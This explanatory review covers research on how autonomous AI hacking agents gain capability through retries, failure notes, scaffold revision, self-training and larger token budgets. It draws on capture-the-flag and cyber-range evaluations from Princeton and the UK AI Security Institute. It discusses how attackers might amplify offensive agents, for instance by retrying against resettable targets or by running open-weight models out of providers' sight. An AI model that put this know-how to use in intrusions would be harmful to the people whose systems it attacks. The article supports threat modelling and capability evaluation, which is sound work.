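# Which Adaptation Mechanisms Make Autonomous Hacking Agents Dangerous

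## How an attacking AI agent can adapt

An autonomous hacking agent is an AI system that tries to break into computers with little or no human direction. Governments and AI developers test such agents to learn how much harm a new model could do if someone misused it. These tests usually measure the agent as it is on the day of the test, but attackers can also let it learn from its mistakes, run it again, give it better tools or retrain it. How much each of these raises the danger matters for threat models, which describe who might attack, with what and how. It also matters for capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

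### Agents, challenges and ranges

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and responds to text with text. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. On its own, a model can only write. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes an action, software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". The software around the model is called the scaffold. It holds the model's tools, memory and instructions, and sets how work is divided when several copies of a model cooperate. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its actions and their results.

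Most public measurements of hacking agents come from two sorts of exercise. The first is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), in which the agent must exploit a weakness in a small target to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Some CTFs come from competitions for high-school students. Others are expert tasks that no model could complete before April 2025, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Even the hard ones test skills in isolation.

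A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent can try a whole attack, moving from one machine to the next. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, a corporate network with a 32-step attack and an industrial control system with a 7-step attack. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human 20 hours. Both ranges start after the initial break-in, because AISI gives the agent its first foothold in the network.

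### Where the improvement is kept

An adaptation mechanism is a way for an agent's later actions to improve because of its earlier ones, or because of work someone did between attempts. There are four mechanisms, and they differ in where the improvement is stored.

A language model is like a student who is trying to open a combination lock using a sheet of clues, and who forgets each sitting as soon as it ends. She keeps only her long-standing habits and whatever is on the desk. During one sitting, she notices that the second clue is a date, writes this down, and reads the remaining clues as dates too. This is in-context learning. The improvement is stored in her notes, which correspond to the model's working text, and is lost when they are thrown away.

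An agent can attempt the same task twenty times, starting fresh each time, and succeed on the fourteenth. This is retry and search, which improves only the outcome, by keeping the attempt that worked. The agent is no more capable than before. A better scaffold gives the agent reference material and checklists that remain available for later attempts and that any other model could use just as well. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. Training on records of the agent's past successes can build good habits into the model, so that it no longer needs written reminders.

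The mechanisms combine when anything carries over from one sitting to the next. Suppose the student leaves herself a note on why the last attempt failed. The new sitting is a retry, reading the note is in-context learning, and the folder that holds the note is part of the scaffold. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes this arrangement for software agents. After a failure, a second agent works out the cause and saves a short lesson in a long-term store. When a similar task comes up, the software adds the lesson to the front of the model's working text, without changing the model's weights. Because the mechanisms can combine in this way, an experiment that credits a gain to one of them needs a comparison run in which only that mechanism differs.

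*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, compares five ways of improving an agent on the same budget. It formally describes an agent as a model, a memory and a scaffold. An inner loop lets the agent act up to N times within one attempt and adds every action and its result to the memory. An outer loop starts up to k attempts, each with an empty memory, and stops at the first success. In-context learning happens in the inner loop as the memory fills, and retrying means a larger k. The other two mechanisms replace the scaffold or the model.

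Other surveys group the methods differently. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by which component changes and by whether it changes within an attempt or between attempts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) lists five kinds of enhancement. The categories correspond roughly as follows.

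| Mechanism | Wei and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | More rounds of interaction | Context, changed within an attempt | Prompting |
| Retry and search | Repeated sampling; rewriting the prompt after a failure | None for a plain retry | Solution choice |
| Scaffold | Workflow refinement | Tools, architecture, stored memory | Tools; scaffolding |
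| Fine-tuning | Self-training | Model | Data for fine-tuning |

The third column has a gap because Gao and colleagues define self-evolution as a change with a lasting effect on how the agent behaves, and a plain retry changes nothing in the agent. That definition makes sense for someone who wants to build a better agent, but it leaves out retrying, which may be enough by itself for an attacker who needs to get in only once. Davidson and colleagues warn that their own categories often overlap, since scaffolds commonly generate several candidate solutions and then choose among them.

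### What a verifier adds to retries

Twenty sittings help the student because the lock opens when she succeeds. If she had written twenty essays instead, she would still have to work out which was best. A verifier is a signal that reliably shows whether an attempt succeeded, and Wei and colleagues argue that hacking has unusually many of them. For example, a decrypted message is readable, and an intruder who gains higher privileges on a server can see that immediately. In a CTF, the verifier is the captured flag.

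An early experiment on ordinary programming shows how much the benefit of extra attempts depends on the signal used to choose among them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested a model on 164 small programming problems, each with automatic tests that check a solution. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 37.7%. With 100 attempts per problem, the score rose to 44.5% when the researchers chose the solution to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, and to 77.5% when they used the tests to choose.

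Retries also need variety, because repeating the same mistake doesn't help. In the same study, the best randomness setting was low when the model had one try and high when it had a hundred. An agent tuned to do well on its first attempt is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous over many attempts.

A verifier can also guide a single long attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit repeated answers to the same question. On expert-level academic questions, resubmitting added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they got only a neutral acknowledgement. But on three of the paper's five main benchmarks, correctness feedback made no significant difference, so its value depends on whether a model has something useful to try next.

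In a real intrusion, an agent can verify only part of what the attacker wants. It can easily confirm that it has gained access, so it can retry until it gets in. It has no comparable signal for stealth, because it is much harder to confirm from inside the network whether anyone has noticed the intrusion.

### Resettable and one-chance targets

A resettable target is one that an attacker can attack again from the same starting state, or that exists in several identical copies. One example from Wei and colleagues is a program file on the attacker's own machine, which the attacker can take apart as often as they like. A one-chance target records failed attempts or reacts to them. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords or alert the defenders.

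Whether the target can be reset determines which mechanisms the attacker can use. Against a resettable target, a failed attempt uses up only computing time, so retrying is worthwhile as long as success is worth more than the computing costs. Against a one-chance target, the agent gets a single attempt (k = 1 in the outer loop). It can still learn during that attempt, but it cannot undo a bad step, so most of its improvement has to come from practising on other material beforehand. Wei and colleagues consider an attacker who first gathers information about the target and builds a copy to rehearse on. The agent can retry on the copy, and what it learns applies to the real target to the extent that the copy is accurate.

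Most real organisations probably lie somewhere between the two extremes. One failed login rarely raises an alarm, but a thousand may. An attacker who does not care which company they breach can also try once at each of many similar companies, which is something like having repeated attempts at one.

The Princeton and AISI papers define "stateful" differently. Wei and colleagues at Princeton call one-chance targets "stateful" and resettable ones "non-stateful". McFadyen and colleagues at AISI call a task "stateful" if its environment persists between the turns of one attempt, so that a file the agent creates in its third action still exists in its tenth. Their CTFs are stateful by that definition, even though the evaluators ran each one five times from the start. The same challenge can therefore be stateful in the AISI paper and non-stateful in the Princeton one.

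### Counting successes over several attempts

The usual measure of retrying is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Evaluators could estimate it by making k attempts and noting whether any worked, but with few attempts the answer would swing widely from one experiment to the next. Chen and colleagues proposed a steadier method: make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and ask what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one of them. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the estimate for one task is

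pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose an agent has attacked one challenge 12 times and captured the flag 3 times. There are C(12, 4) = 495 ways to pick four attempts. Nine attempts failed, so C(9, 4) = 126 of those groups contain only failures. Pass@4, the estimated chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is therefore 1 − 126/495, or about 75%, while the estimate for a single attempt is 3/12, or 25%. Both figures describe the same agent, and a report that prints only one of them leaves out the number of tries behind it.

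Chen and colleagues show that taking 25% as the chance of success and computing 1 − 0.75⁴, which gives 68%, is biased. The 25% is only an estimate from three successes in twelve attempts, and the error in that estimate makes the result too low on average. The better formula also has limits. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that it assumes independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, it gives a pass@10 of exactly 100%, because any ten of those attempts must include at least one success, but this doesn't mean that ten new attempts would be certain to include one.

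An agent's attempts are no longer independent once it reads notes on its last failure. For these retries, Wei and colleagues drop the formula that assumes independence and count the share of challenges solved by the k-th attempt. For targets that allow only one attempt, they report pass@1.

An agent's average pass@1 over a set of challenges doesn't determine how much it gains from more attempts. If an agent with an average of 25% has a one-in-four chance on every challenge, four independent attempts at each raise its score to about 68%. If it solves a quarter of the challenges every time and the rest never, more attempts add nothing.

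### What gives a mechanism weight

How much a mechanism should count in a threat model or capability threshold depends first on the size of its gain relative to its cost. Davidson and colleagues compared gains by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For most of the techniques they surveyed, it would have needed more than five times as much, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They worked from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Running costs varied far more, with some techniques adding nothing and others making each use about a hundred times as expensive. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets show what well-funded attackers could achieve, while results at low budgets show what others could.

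Adapting an agent can take skill as well as money. Running an agent again takes almost no skill, but building a good scaffold or a clean set of training records takes more, unless the agent can do the work itself. Wei and colleagues worry about that case in particular, because self-improvement without expert knowledge could also help less sophisticated attackers. Once someone publishes an improved scaffold or model, others can use it without the skill needed to build it.

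Some improvements also carry over to new targets better than others. Wei and colleagues distinguish the computing power an attacker uses during an attack, which mostly helps with the task at hand, from the computing power used in preparation, which generally builds abilities that transfer. A successful retry gets the agent into one machine, but better training can also help it attack the next. Testing the agent on machines it has never seen can show whether the training does help there.

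Most public evidence does not cover defended targets, which are a harder test. AISI states that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools and do not penalize agents for setting off alerts. A noisy agent therefore scores as well as a quiet one. Retrying is probably the mechanism that active defenders would weaken most, since every failed attempt gives them another chance to notice the agent.

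Adaptation mechanisms also differ in how visible they are to the model's provider. A company that runs a model on its own servers can inspect the text going in and out, so it has a chance of spotting an agent that repeatedly attacks the same target. It can see the scaffold, which may run on the attacker's machine, only through the text the scaffold sends. The company may see nothing if the attacker uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and fine-tune privately. Bengio and colleagues note that people can use such models outside monitored environments, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that nobody can recall them after release.

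The last test is evidence of real use. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their operations, but giving weight to a particular mechanism would also require evidence of that mechanism at work. Such evidence could include logs where an agent changes its approach after a failure, or a recovered model that someone has retrained on earlier attacks.

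## Five ways of improving an agent compared at one budget

Most studies of hacking agents test one improvement at a time, each with its own model and challenges, so their gains are hard to compare. A Princeton study by Wei and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, appears to be the only public experiment that compares all four mechanisms side by side. Wei and colleagues found that an attacker could raise the agent's success rate by more than 40% for less than $36.

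### The agent, the challenges and the budget

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from 2024 with 32 billion weights. Wei and colleagues reused the scaffold from an earlier research agent but removed the option to give up. Except in the tests of longer runs, each attempt lasted at most 20 rounds of one action and its result.

The challenges came from three collections. InterCode CTF has 100 tasks from a competition for high-school students, NYU CTF has 200 from a competition run by New York University, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions. Ten of the InterCode tasks were impossible, mostly because they depended on servers that no longer existed. The researchers split the other 90 into 54 for practice and 36 for testing, and balanced the two sets by how often the unimproved agent solved each task. They tested retries and longer runs on all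 three collections, and the other three improvements only on InterCode.

The budget was 8 GPU hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, which is equivalent to one chip for eight hours or four chips for two. The agent had no outside help, such as web searches or hints from a person or a stronger model. It could learn only from its own attempts and from whether it had captured the flag. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help because they wanted to measure the risk from the model itself.

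### Plain retries and longer runs

In an average single attempt, the unimproved agent solved 58% of the 36 test challenges, or about 21 of them. With ten independent attempts at each, it solved 81%, or about 29. The first retry helped most, cutting the average number of unsolved challenges from 15.1 to 11.5. The tenth attempt cut it only from 7.3 to 7.0. Wei and colleagues describe this flattening with a curve that other researchers had fitted to repeated sampling. With two positive constants a and b, it can be written as

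pass@k ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b)).

Setting a to 0.54 and b to 0.40 reproduces the InterCode results to within two percentage points. The curve keeps rising but flattens, because the agent soon solves the challenges on which it has a fair chance and is left with those it almost always fails.

Letting the agent run for more rounds helped less. The average number of unsolved InterCode challenges fell from 18.7 with a limit of 10 rounds to 16.2 with 20 and 15.1 with 30, and raising the limit beyond 40 brought no further gain. One reason is that the agent tended to get stuck. In one run with a 60-round limit, it began repeating the same output in round 5 and continued until the end.

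Another reason, seen on the NYU challenges, is that other failures replaced the ones that extra rounds prevented. When the limit rose from 10 rounds to 30, the number of challenges on which the agent ran out of rounds fell from 131 to 73. But failures because the agent wrote actions that the scaffold could not read rose from 14 to 61, and failures because its working text overflowed rose from 13 to 32. Total failures barely changed, from 194.9 to 193.2 out of 200.

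Long runs also use up the budget quickly. It covers up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds at each InterCode test challenge, but only 5 attempts of 50 rounds. A 50-round attempt has two and a half times as many rounds but uses more than six times as much of the budget, probably because the transcript grows and the model has to process more text in each later round.

### Notes on what went wrong

The third improvement is to retry with notes. After each failure, the model writes a short note on what to avoid and what to try next, and the software adds the note to the task description for the next attempt. Wei and colleagues call this iterative prompt refinement and found it the most effective of the five at the full budget.

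Notes should help because independent retries start with the same information. If the agent has a wrong idea about a challenge, it will probably have the same idea next time, and a note can rule it out. In one example, the agent was guessing keys for an encrypted file. Its note contained an instruction to stop guessing and a list of other approaches, and the agent captured the flag on its next attempt, although a plain retry might also have succeeded.

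However, the advantage over plain retries was small. After five attempts per challenge, the agent with notes left an average of 8.0 of the 36 challenges unsolved, compared with 8.9 for the agent without them. After ten attempts, the averages were 6.7 and 7.0. The study's two measurements of the unimproved agent's first attempt, 16.2 and 15.1 unsolved challenges, differ by more than either gap.

Each attempt also uses more of the budget when the agent has notes. The researchers estimate that the budget allows 33 plain attempts per challenge but only 15 with notes, so ten plain attempts use about as much as four or five with notes. At that point, the agent with notes still had 8 or 9 challenges unsolved, compared with 7 for plain retries. If notes are ahead once the whole budget is used up, they must gain that lead in the later attempts.

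Wei and colleagues also credit the notes with teaching the agent to format its actions correctly, but the notes probably didn't cause that improvement. Formatting failures fell from 2.9 challenges to 0.2 with the notes, and from 2.4 to 0.1 with plain retries.

Later research, mostly outside hacking, suggests that the value of such notes varies a lot between models and tasks. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave three models six attempts at each web task and compared three methods of keeping notes with plain retries. Each method beat plain retries in some settings and did worse in others. On a simulated shopping site, for example, written reflections raised one model's success rate from 39% to 55% and lowered another's from 50% to 46%.

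Notes can do harm because a failed attempt does not show what would have worked, and a wrong or incomplete diagnosis can keep the agent on a bad approach that a fresh attempt might have abandoned. *CoMem* (2026) adds that the model writing the notes is the one that failed, so successive notes tend to repeat the same explanation. In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues randomly withheld the notes from a quarter of the retries. On one set of tasks, this raised the final success rate from 76% to 81%, while plain retries reached 75%.

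Newer models may write better notes. *DecompGym* (2026) tests models on designing algorithms for optimisation problems. Out of 119 first attempts that failed, a single retry with a note solved 94, while a fresh retry solved 67. The retry with a note also included the earlier solution, so the note may not explain all of the improvement. In 43 of the 59 retries that still failed after a note, the feedback showed only that the result had missed its target, which is as little information as a hacking agent gets from a rejected flag.

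*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test on hacking tasks. It gave agents built on the open model Kimi-K2.5 up to 16 attempts per target, and compared an agent that kept notes on each target with one that simply retried. Notes raised the success rate on CTF challenges (from 39.6% to 43.2%) and on real software flaws that the agent had to find for itself (from 20.0% to 27.5%), but lowered it on simulated penetration tests (from 60.6% to 54.5%). It is reasonable to assume in a threat model that attackers will add notes to their retries, since doing so is easy, but the evidence doesn't support adding a fixed amount to their success rate.

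### Training only on successes

The fourth improvement was self-training. Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on each of the 54 practice challenges, and it captured 33 flags. They then trained the model to reproduce only the records of those 33 successful runs. They trained one version for 5 epochs (passes through the records) and another for 10.

*The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei's summary for a wider audience, also describes the training data as only the agent's successful trajectories. The method the team adapted normally makes some use of failures, by giving the model hints and asking it to explain its way to a solution, but hints would have broken the rule against outside help. The agent's failures therefore shaped only its notes, which lasted for one challenge, so it kept nothing it learned about dead ends. Training on successes changed the weights, which carried over to new challenges,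 but could only reinforce approaches that had already worked.

Wei and colleagues report that the version trained for 5 epochs beat the original on unseen test challenges at every number of attempts. The version trained for 10 epochs had a higher pass@1 on the practice challenges but a lower pass@k for large k on both practice and test challenges. It also got stuck repeating itself on twice as many test challenges (1.8 per run instead of 0.9).

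Training on records of successful attempts makes the approaches in them more likely and all others less likely. This helps a first attempt but makes later attempts more similar to one another. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect in mathematics and argues that training makes the chance of success more uneven across problems, so extra attempts add less. For example, a model with a 50% chance on each of two challenges has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of 94%. If training raises its chance on the first challenge to 100% and lowers its chance on the second to 10%, pass@1 rises to 55% but pass@4 drops to 67%, because the first challenge no longer needs retries and retries on the second rarely succeed.

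Dang and colleagues saw this pattern in small models they trained on school mathematics. With longer training, single-attempt success kept rising, but success over 4 or 32 attempts peaked early. When they sampled 100 solutions per problem, the longer-trained models' solutions converged on a single line of reasoning. They also found a way to recover most of the lost variety with little extra compute while keeping the gain in single-attempt success, so a determined attacker may not have to accept the trade-off.

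Researchers disagree about how general the loss of variety is. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss over up to ten attempts in models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reviews a more recent experiment in which training a model on its own samples, a method closer to the Princeton researchers', raised pass@1 but flattened pass@16. In one setting, this model chose words more randomly than one trained by reinforcement learning, yet its pass@16 was lower. Wei and colleagues attribute the loss in their study to less random output, which may be only part of the explanation.

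The benefit of self-training in the Princeton study is also uncertain. In its breakdown of failures on the 36 test challenges, the original agent failed 16.2 on average, the version trained for 5 epochs failed 16.8, and the one trained for 10 epochs failed 16.6. These numbers don't fit the reported improvement, although the differences are all smaller than one challenge. Training on 33 successful records probably had little effect on a single attempt at a new challenge.

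### Revising the workflow

The fifth improvement changed the scaffold's workflow, which is the sequence of steps that turns the model's input into an action, such as planning first or comparing several possible actions before choosing one. Wei and colleagues had the same Qwen model design new workflows. It read the earlier workflows and their scores on the 54 practice challenges, then wrote a new one.

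After two revisions, the agent left an average of 13.2 of the 36 test challenges unsolved per attempt, down from 16.2 originally. After nine revisions it left 13.4. The biggest change was in failures caused by actions that the scaffold could not parse, which accounted for 2.9 unsolved challenges with the original agent and none after revision. An agent that already used its tools reliably would have had less to gain.

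Results varied a lot from one revision to the next because the designer saw only one number, the share of practice challenges solved. Suppose a workflow has a 60% chance of solving each of 54 challenges. Luck alone will typically move its score by about 7 percentage points from one run to the next, and averaging five runs still leaves about 3 points of noise. A revision that is truly 2 points better can easily score worse than the workflow it replaces. The score also doesn't show which step caused a failure.

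Better measurement would have taken a lot of compute. Writing a new workflow took 0.06 GPU hours, but evaluating workflows on the practice challenges took about 2 hours per revision, so the 8-hour budget covers only about three revisions. *SelfOp* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in security agents generally, where developers resort to small, unreliable validation sets because each test requires running the whole agent.

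Ullah and colleagues' own agents learned from the details of their failures as well as from their scores. They used these details to revise written guidance that applied to new tasks, without any change to the models' weights. With fewer than 200 training examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved from 49% to 67.5% at reproducing known flaws in real software, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini from 38% to 55%. Guidance that one model wrote also helped the other. Unlike the Princeton agent, these agents had outside information during learning, including descriptions of the flaws and the patches that fixed them.

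Fan and colleagues let the agent revise its scaffold between attempts at the same target. Across four open models and three benchmarks, its solve rate was 13.6 percentage points higher than with 16 plain retries, and it used 17.5% fewer tokens. Plain retries added only 1.4 points between the fourth attempt and the sixteenth. The starting scaffold was deliberately minimal, which left plenty of room for improvement. But the revised agents also beat the best human-designed agents by 14 points on average, though those had only four attempts.

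In the Princeton study, revising the scaffold was slow preparation that had to improve results on new challenges. In *CyberEvolver*, the agent revises its scaffold during the attack, using what it has just learned about that target. This makes scaffold revision a direct alternative to retries and notes, and on this evidence it works better than either. Like them, it needs a target that the agent can attack again.

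### What the 40% measures

The "more than 40%" gain is relative to the unimproved agent's average success rate of 0.58 in one 20-round attempt. A 40% increase raises that rate to about 0.81, a gain of about 23 percentage points, or roughly 8 of the 36 test challenges.

The baseline also comes from only one attempt per challenge, while the improved figure comes from several, up to 15 when the agent keeps notes. Most of the gain comes from the extra attempts, since ten plain retries per challenge already give a relative gain of 39% without any learning. The higher figure is still the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying, but it does not mean that the agent became 40% more skilled.

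Relative gains can also make small changes look large. When the agent got 30 rounds instead of 10 on the NYU collection, its average score rose by a third, but only from 5.1 to 6.8 challenges out of 200.

### How the target changes the ranking

The table gives the average number of InterCode test challenges left unsolved, from the failure counts that Wei and colleagues published. Lower is better.

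| Improvement | Attempts per challenge | Unsolved, out of 36 | Possible against a one-chance target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15.1 and 16.2 (two measurements) | Yes |
| Plain retries | 10 | 7.0 | No |
| Retries with notes | 10 | 6.7 | No |
| Longer run (30 rounds) | 1 | 15.1 | Yes |
| Self-training (5 epochs) | 1 | 16.8 | Yes |
| Revised workflow (2 revisions) | 1 | 13.2 | Yes |

Against a resettable target, extra attempts help far more than the other four methods. Self-training and workflow revision do poorly because they use much of the budget before the attack begins. Self-training took 7.1 of the 8 GPU hours, leaving time for at most three attempts per challenge.

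The two best methods are unavailable against a target that allows only one attempt. Of the other three, workflow revision comes first by these counts, longer runs second and self-training last, though the gap between the last two is small. For the same $36, the agent solved 9.5 more challenges than in its first attempt when it had retries and notes, but only 3 more with the best one-attempt method. The same agent on the same budget is therefore much more dangerous to a target that allows repeated attempts, which is why Wei and colleagues want evaluators to assess the two situations separately.

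Their one-chance results probably overstate how well an attacker would do. The researchers used the same challenges and counted only one attempt at each. No accounts locked, no alarms went off, and the agent could submit several wrong flags within its one attempt. A longer run would be less attractive against a real defender, since every additional action is another chance of detection.

### An old model and a very small budget

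The success rates in the Princeton study are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The Qwen model was well behind the best systems even in 2025, and InterCode's tasks are for school students. The best models began completing expert-level tasks that year, which typically require more than ten years of experience, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A better model could gain more or less from adaptation, because it makes fewer of the formatting mistakes that a new workflow can fix but may also write better notes and workflows. In the experiments by Ullah and colleagues, the stronger model gained 18.5 points and the weaker one 17, so the benefit had not disappeared for the stronger model.

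Results on the harder collections suggest that adaptation helps only if the agent already has some ability. With 20 rounds, the Qwen agent solved an average of 2.6 of Cybench's 40 challenges in one attempt, and 30 rounds did not improve on this. The researchers tried notes, training and a new workflow only on InterCode, so it is unknown whether these would have helped on the harder collections. InterCode's practice and test challenges also came from the same competition, whereas a real attacker would have to build practice material that resembled the target equally well. The study's confidence intervals account only for random variation between attempts, not for the choice of challenges.

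Training had the least favourable conditions. The ban on outside help excluded records from stronger models, which other teams use to train security agents, and the budget allowed very few examples. The comparison also counted all the compute used for training against a single set of 36 challenges. Collecting the records and training for 5 epochs took about 6 GPU hours, enough for roughly 890 plain attempts. That is about 25 extra attempts per challenge, which training cannot match. An attacker with 1,000 similar targets would give up less than one extra attempt per target by training, and would keep the trained model for the next campaign.

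## More tokens and more attempts on hacking challenges

In the Princeton study, the agent did no better when it ran for more than 40 rounds. Newer models can keep making progress for hundreds of rounds. The main public evidence for this comes from AISI and from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Both let agents work far longer on their private challenges than evaluators usually do.

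### Fifty million tokens per attempt

Evaluators often stop an agent when it reaches a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit usually covers everything the model reads, including the working text it rereads every turn. If that text is 100,000 tokens long, the agent reaches a limit of 50 million tokens after only about 500 turns.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests in which AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models from before November 2025 also improved with larger budgets, but by less. AISI says many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake.

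Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. In a set of 70, that would be five or six tasks.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. The first doubling requires 2 million extra tokens per attempt, while the last, from 25 million to 50 million, requires 25 million for the same gain.

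In its study of multi-step attacks, AISI notes that using a larger budget required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent, so an attacker can buy this improvement. It is less clear how far the pattern extends. AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and that results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggest that some software tasks do not show the same steady gains.

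### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues analysed AISI's results on 71 CTF challenges, which cover skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. Ten models made five attempts at each challenge, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The oldest was OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 and the newest was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. The scores count every captured flag, including those reached by unintended shortcuts.

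All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit, although the test for this was lenient. A model's success rate had to be rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Newer models reached higher success rates and gained more from each additional token once they had begun to solve challenges. Both measures had a rank correlation of 0.94 with release date, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

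A higher score can come from solving new challenges or from solving familiar ones more often. To tell these apart, McFadyen and colleagues measured reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of challenges that a model solves in at least two of its five attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the challenges within its reach. Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

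All three measures improved on the CTFs. According to the fitted trends, a challenge of average difficulty was about 49 percentage points more likely to be within reach of the newest model than of the oldest. On challenges already within reach, the newest model's success rate was about 22 points higher, and it used about a quarter as many output tokens per success.

The efficiency comparison is slightly unfair to newer models, because the challenges they solve include harder ones that may need more work. But when McFadyen and colleagues looked only at the 27 challenges that every model could solve, the saving was smaller, at about 60%. They conclude that progress across all their benchmarks came mainly from reach and reliability. Hacking is a partial exception, since the CTFs showed the largest efficiency gain of the six benchmarks they compared.

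In a threat model, greater reach adds targets that an older agent could not have broken into no matter how many times it tried. Reliability matters most against targets that give the attacker only one chance. Efficiency makes it cheaper to attack many targets.

These averages don't show where newer models got worse. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 follow-up, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. An evaluator who tests only the latest model could therefore miss tasks that an older model does better.

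### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit answers repeatedly raised success on all five of their main benchmarks, by 6 to 17 percentage points. They left the hacking tasks out of this analysis because AISI had run those under only one condition, in which the agent always learned whether it had succeeded.

TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, is probably the closest of the five to hacking. Extra submissions added about 10 points there. Telling agents whether each answer was correct let them achieve 90% of that gain by the fifth submission instead of the fourteenth, but made no significant difference to whether they eventually succeeded. Feedback may matter even less in a CTF, because an agent that has found the flag can often recognise it before submitting.

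McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. On difficult academic questions, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench it raised the rate only from 66% to 72%, and the ten runs did better than the single run only once the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. Below that, each run was too short to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short runs than with one long one. This analysis also left out the hacking tasks. CTFs need long sequences of actions, so their results would probably be closer to those on TerminalBench than to those on the academic questions.

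Restarting from scratch may become more attractive again with still larger budgets. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. They scored every submission, so they could track progress during a run and compare it with what plain restarts would achieve.

Their comparison relies on the odds that whoever makes more independent attempts at a problem gets the best result. If two equally skilled people make n and m attempts, with no ties, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first person wins with probability n/(n + m). Someone with ten times as many attempts therefore wins at odds of 10 to 1, whatever the problem. If an agent's solution after ten times as many tokens beats its earlier solution at better odds than that, continuing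 is more useful than starting again.

Several of the agents beat this standard early in their runs, but all four fell below it by the largest budgets. They were still improving, but more slowly than fresh attempts would have. On one packing puzzle, three runs that shared 100 million tokens did better than one long run or ten short ones. The agents lost their advantage after the scaffold shortened their working text a few times. None of these problems involved hacking, but a hacking agent on a long run depends on the same kind of shortening.

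AISI's late successes could be due to luck rather than any advantage of long runs over restarts. McFadyen and colleagues list ten attempts per task for that experiment. If all ten failed in their first 10 million tokens, ten runs stopped at that point would have failed too, despite using 100 million tokens between them. But an agent that tried unrelated ideas, with the same small chance of success at any moment, would have four times as long to succeed between 10 and 50 million tokens as before 10 million. Some of its first successes would therefore come late even if it had learned nothing. The logarithmic curve doesn't settle the question either, because plain retries in the Princeton study also brought steadily smaller gains.

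The scaffold makes the result even harder to interpret. A run of 50 million tokens produces far more text than a model can read at once, so AISI used a compaction tool to keep track of earlier work. In the main experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, when the working text passes 130,000 tokens, the tool replaces the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. A poor summary might omit something the agent discovered and will need later, such as a password. The gain from a larger budget therefore reflects the quality of these summaries as well as reasoning and further tries within the run.

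AISI says it cannot measure how much the scaffold and the model each contributed. It notes that old and new models used the same type of scaffold and that the new ones gained more, so part of the difference must come from the models. To find out where the rest comes from, evaluators could give one model the same total number of tokens in three ways: a long run with summaries, a long run without them, and several independent short runs. Until someone publishes such a comparison on hacking tasks, threat modelers can include the gain from larger budgets but should not attribute all of it to learning within a run.

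### Cost per success

If an attacker can keep trying, a low success rate may only make success more expensive. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

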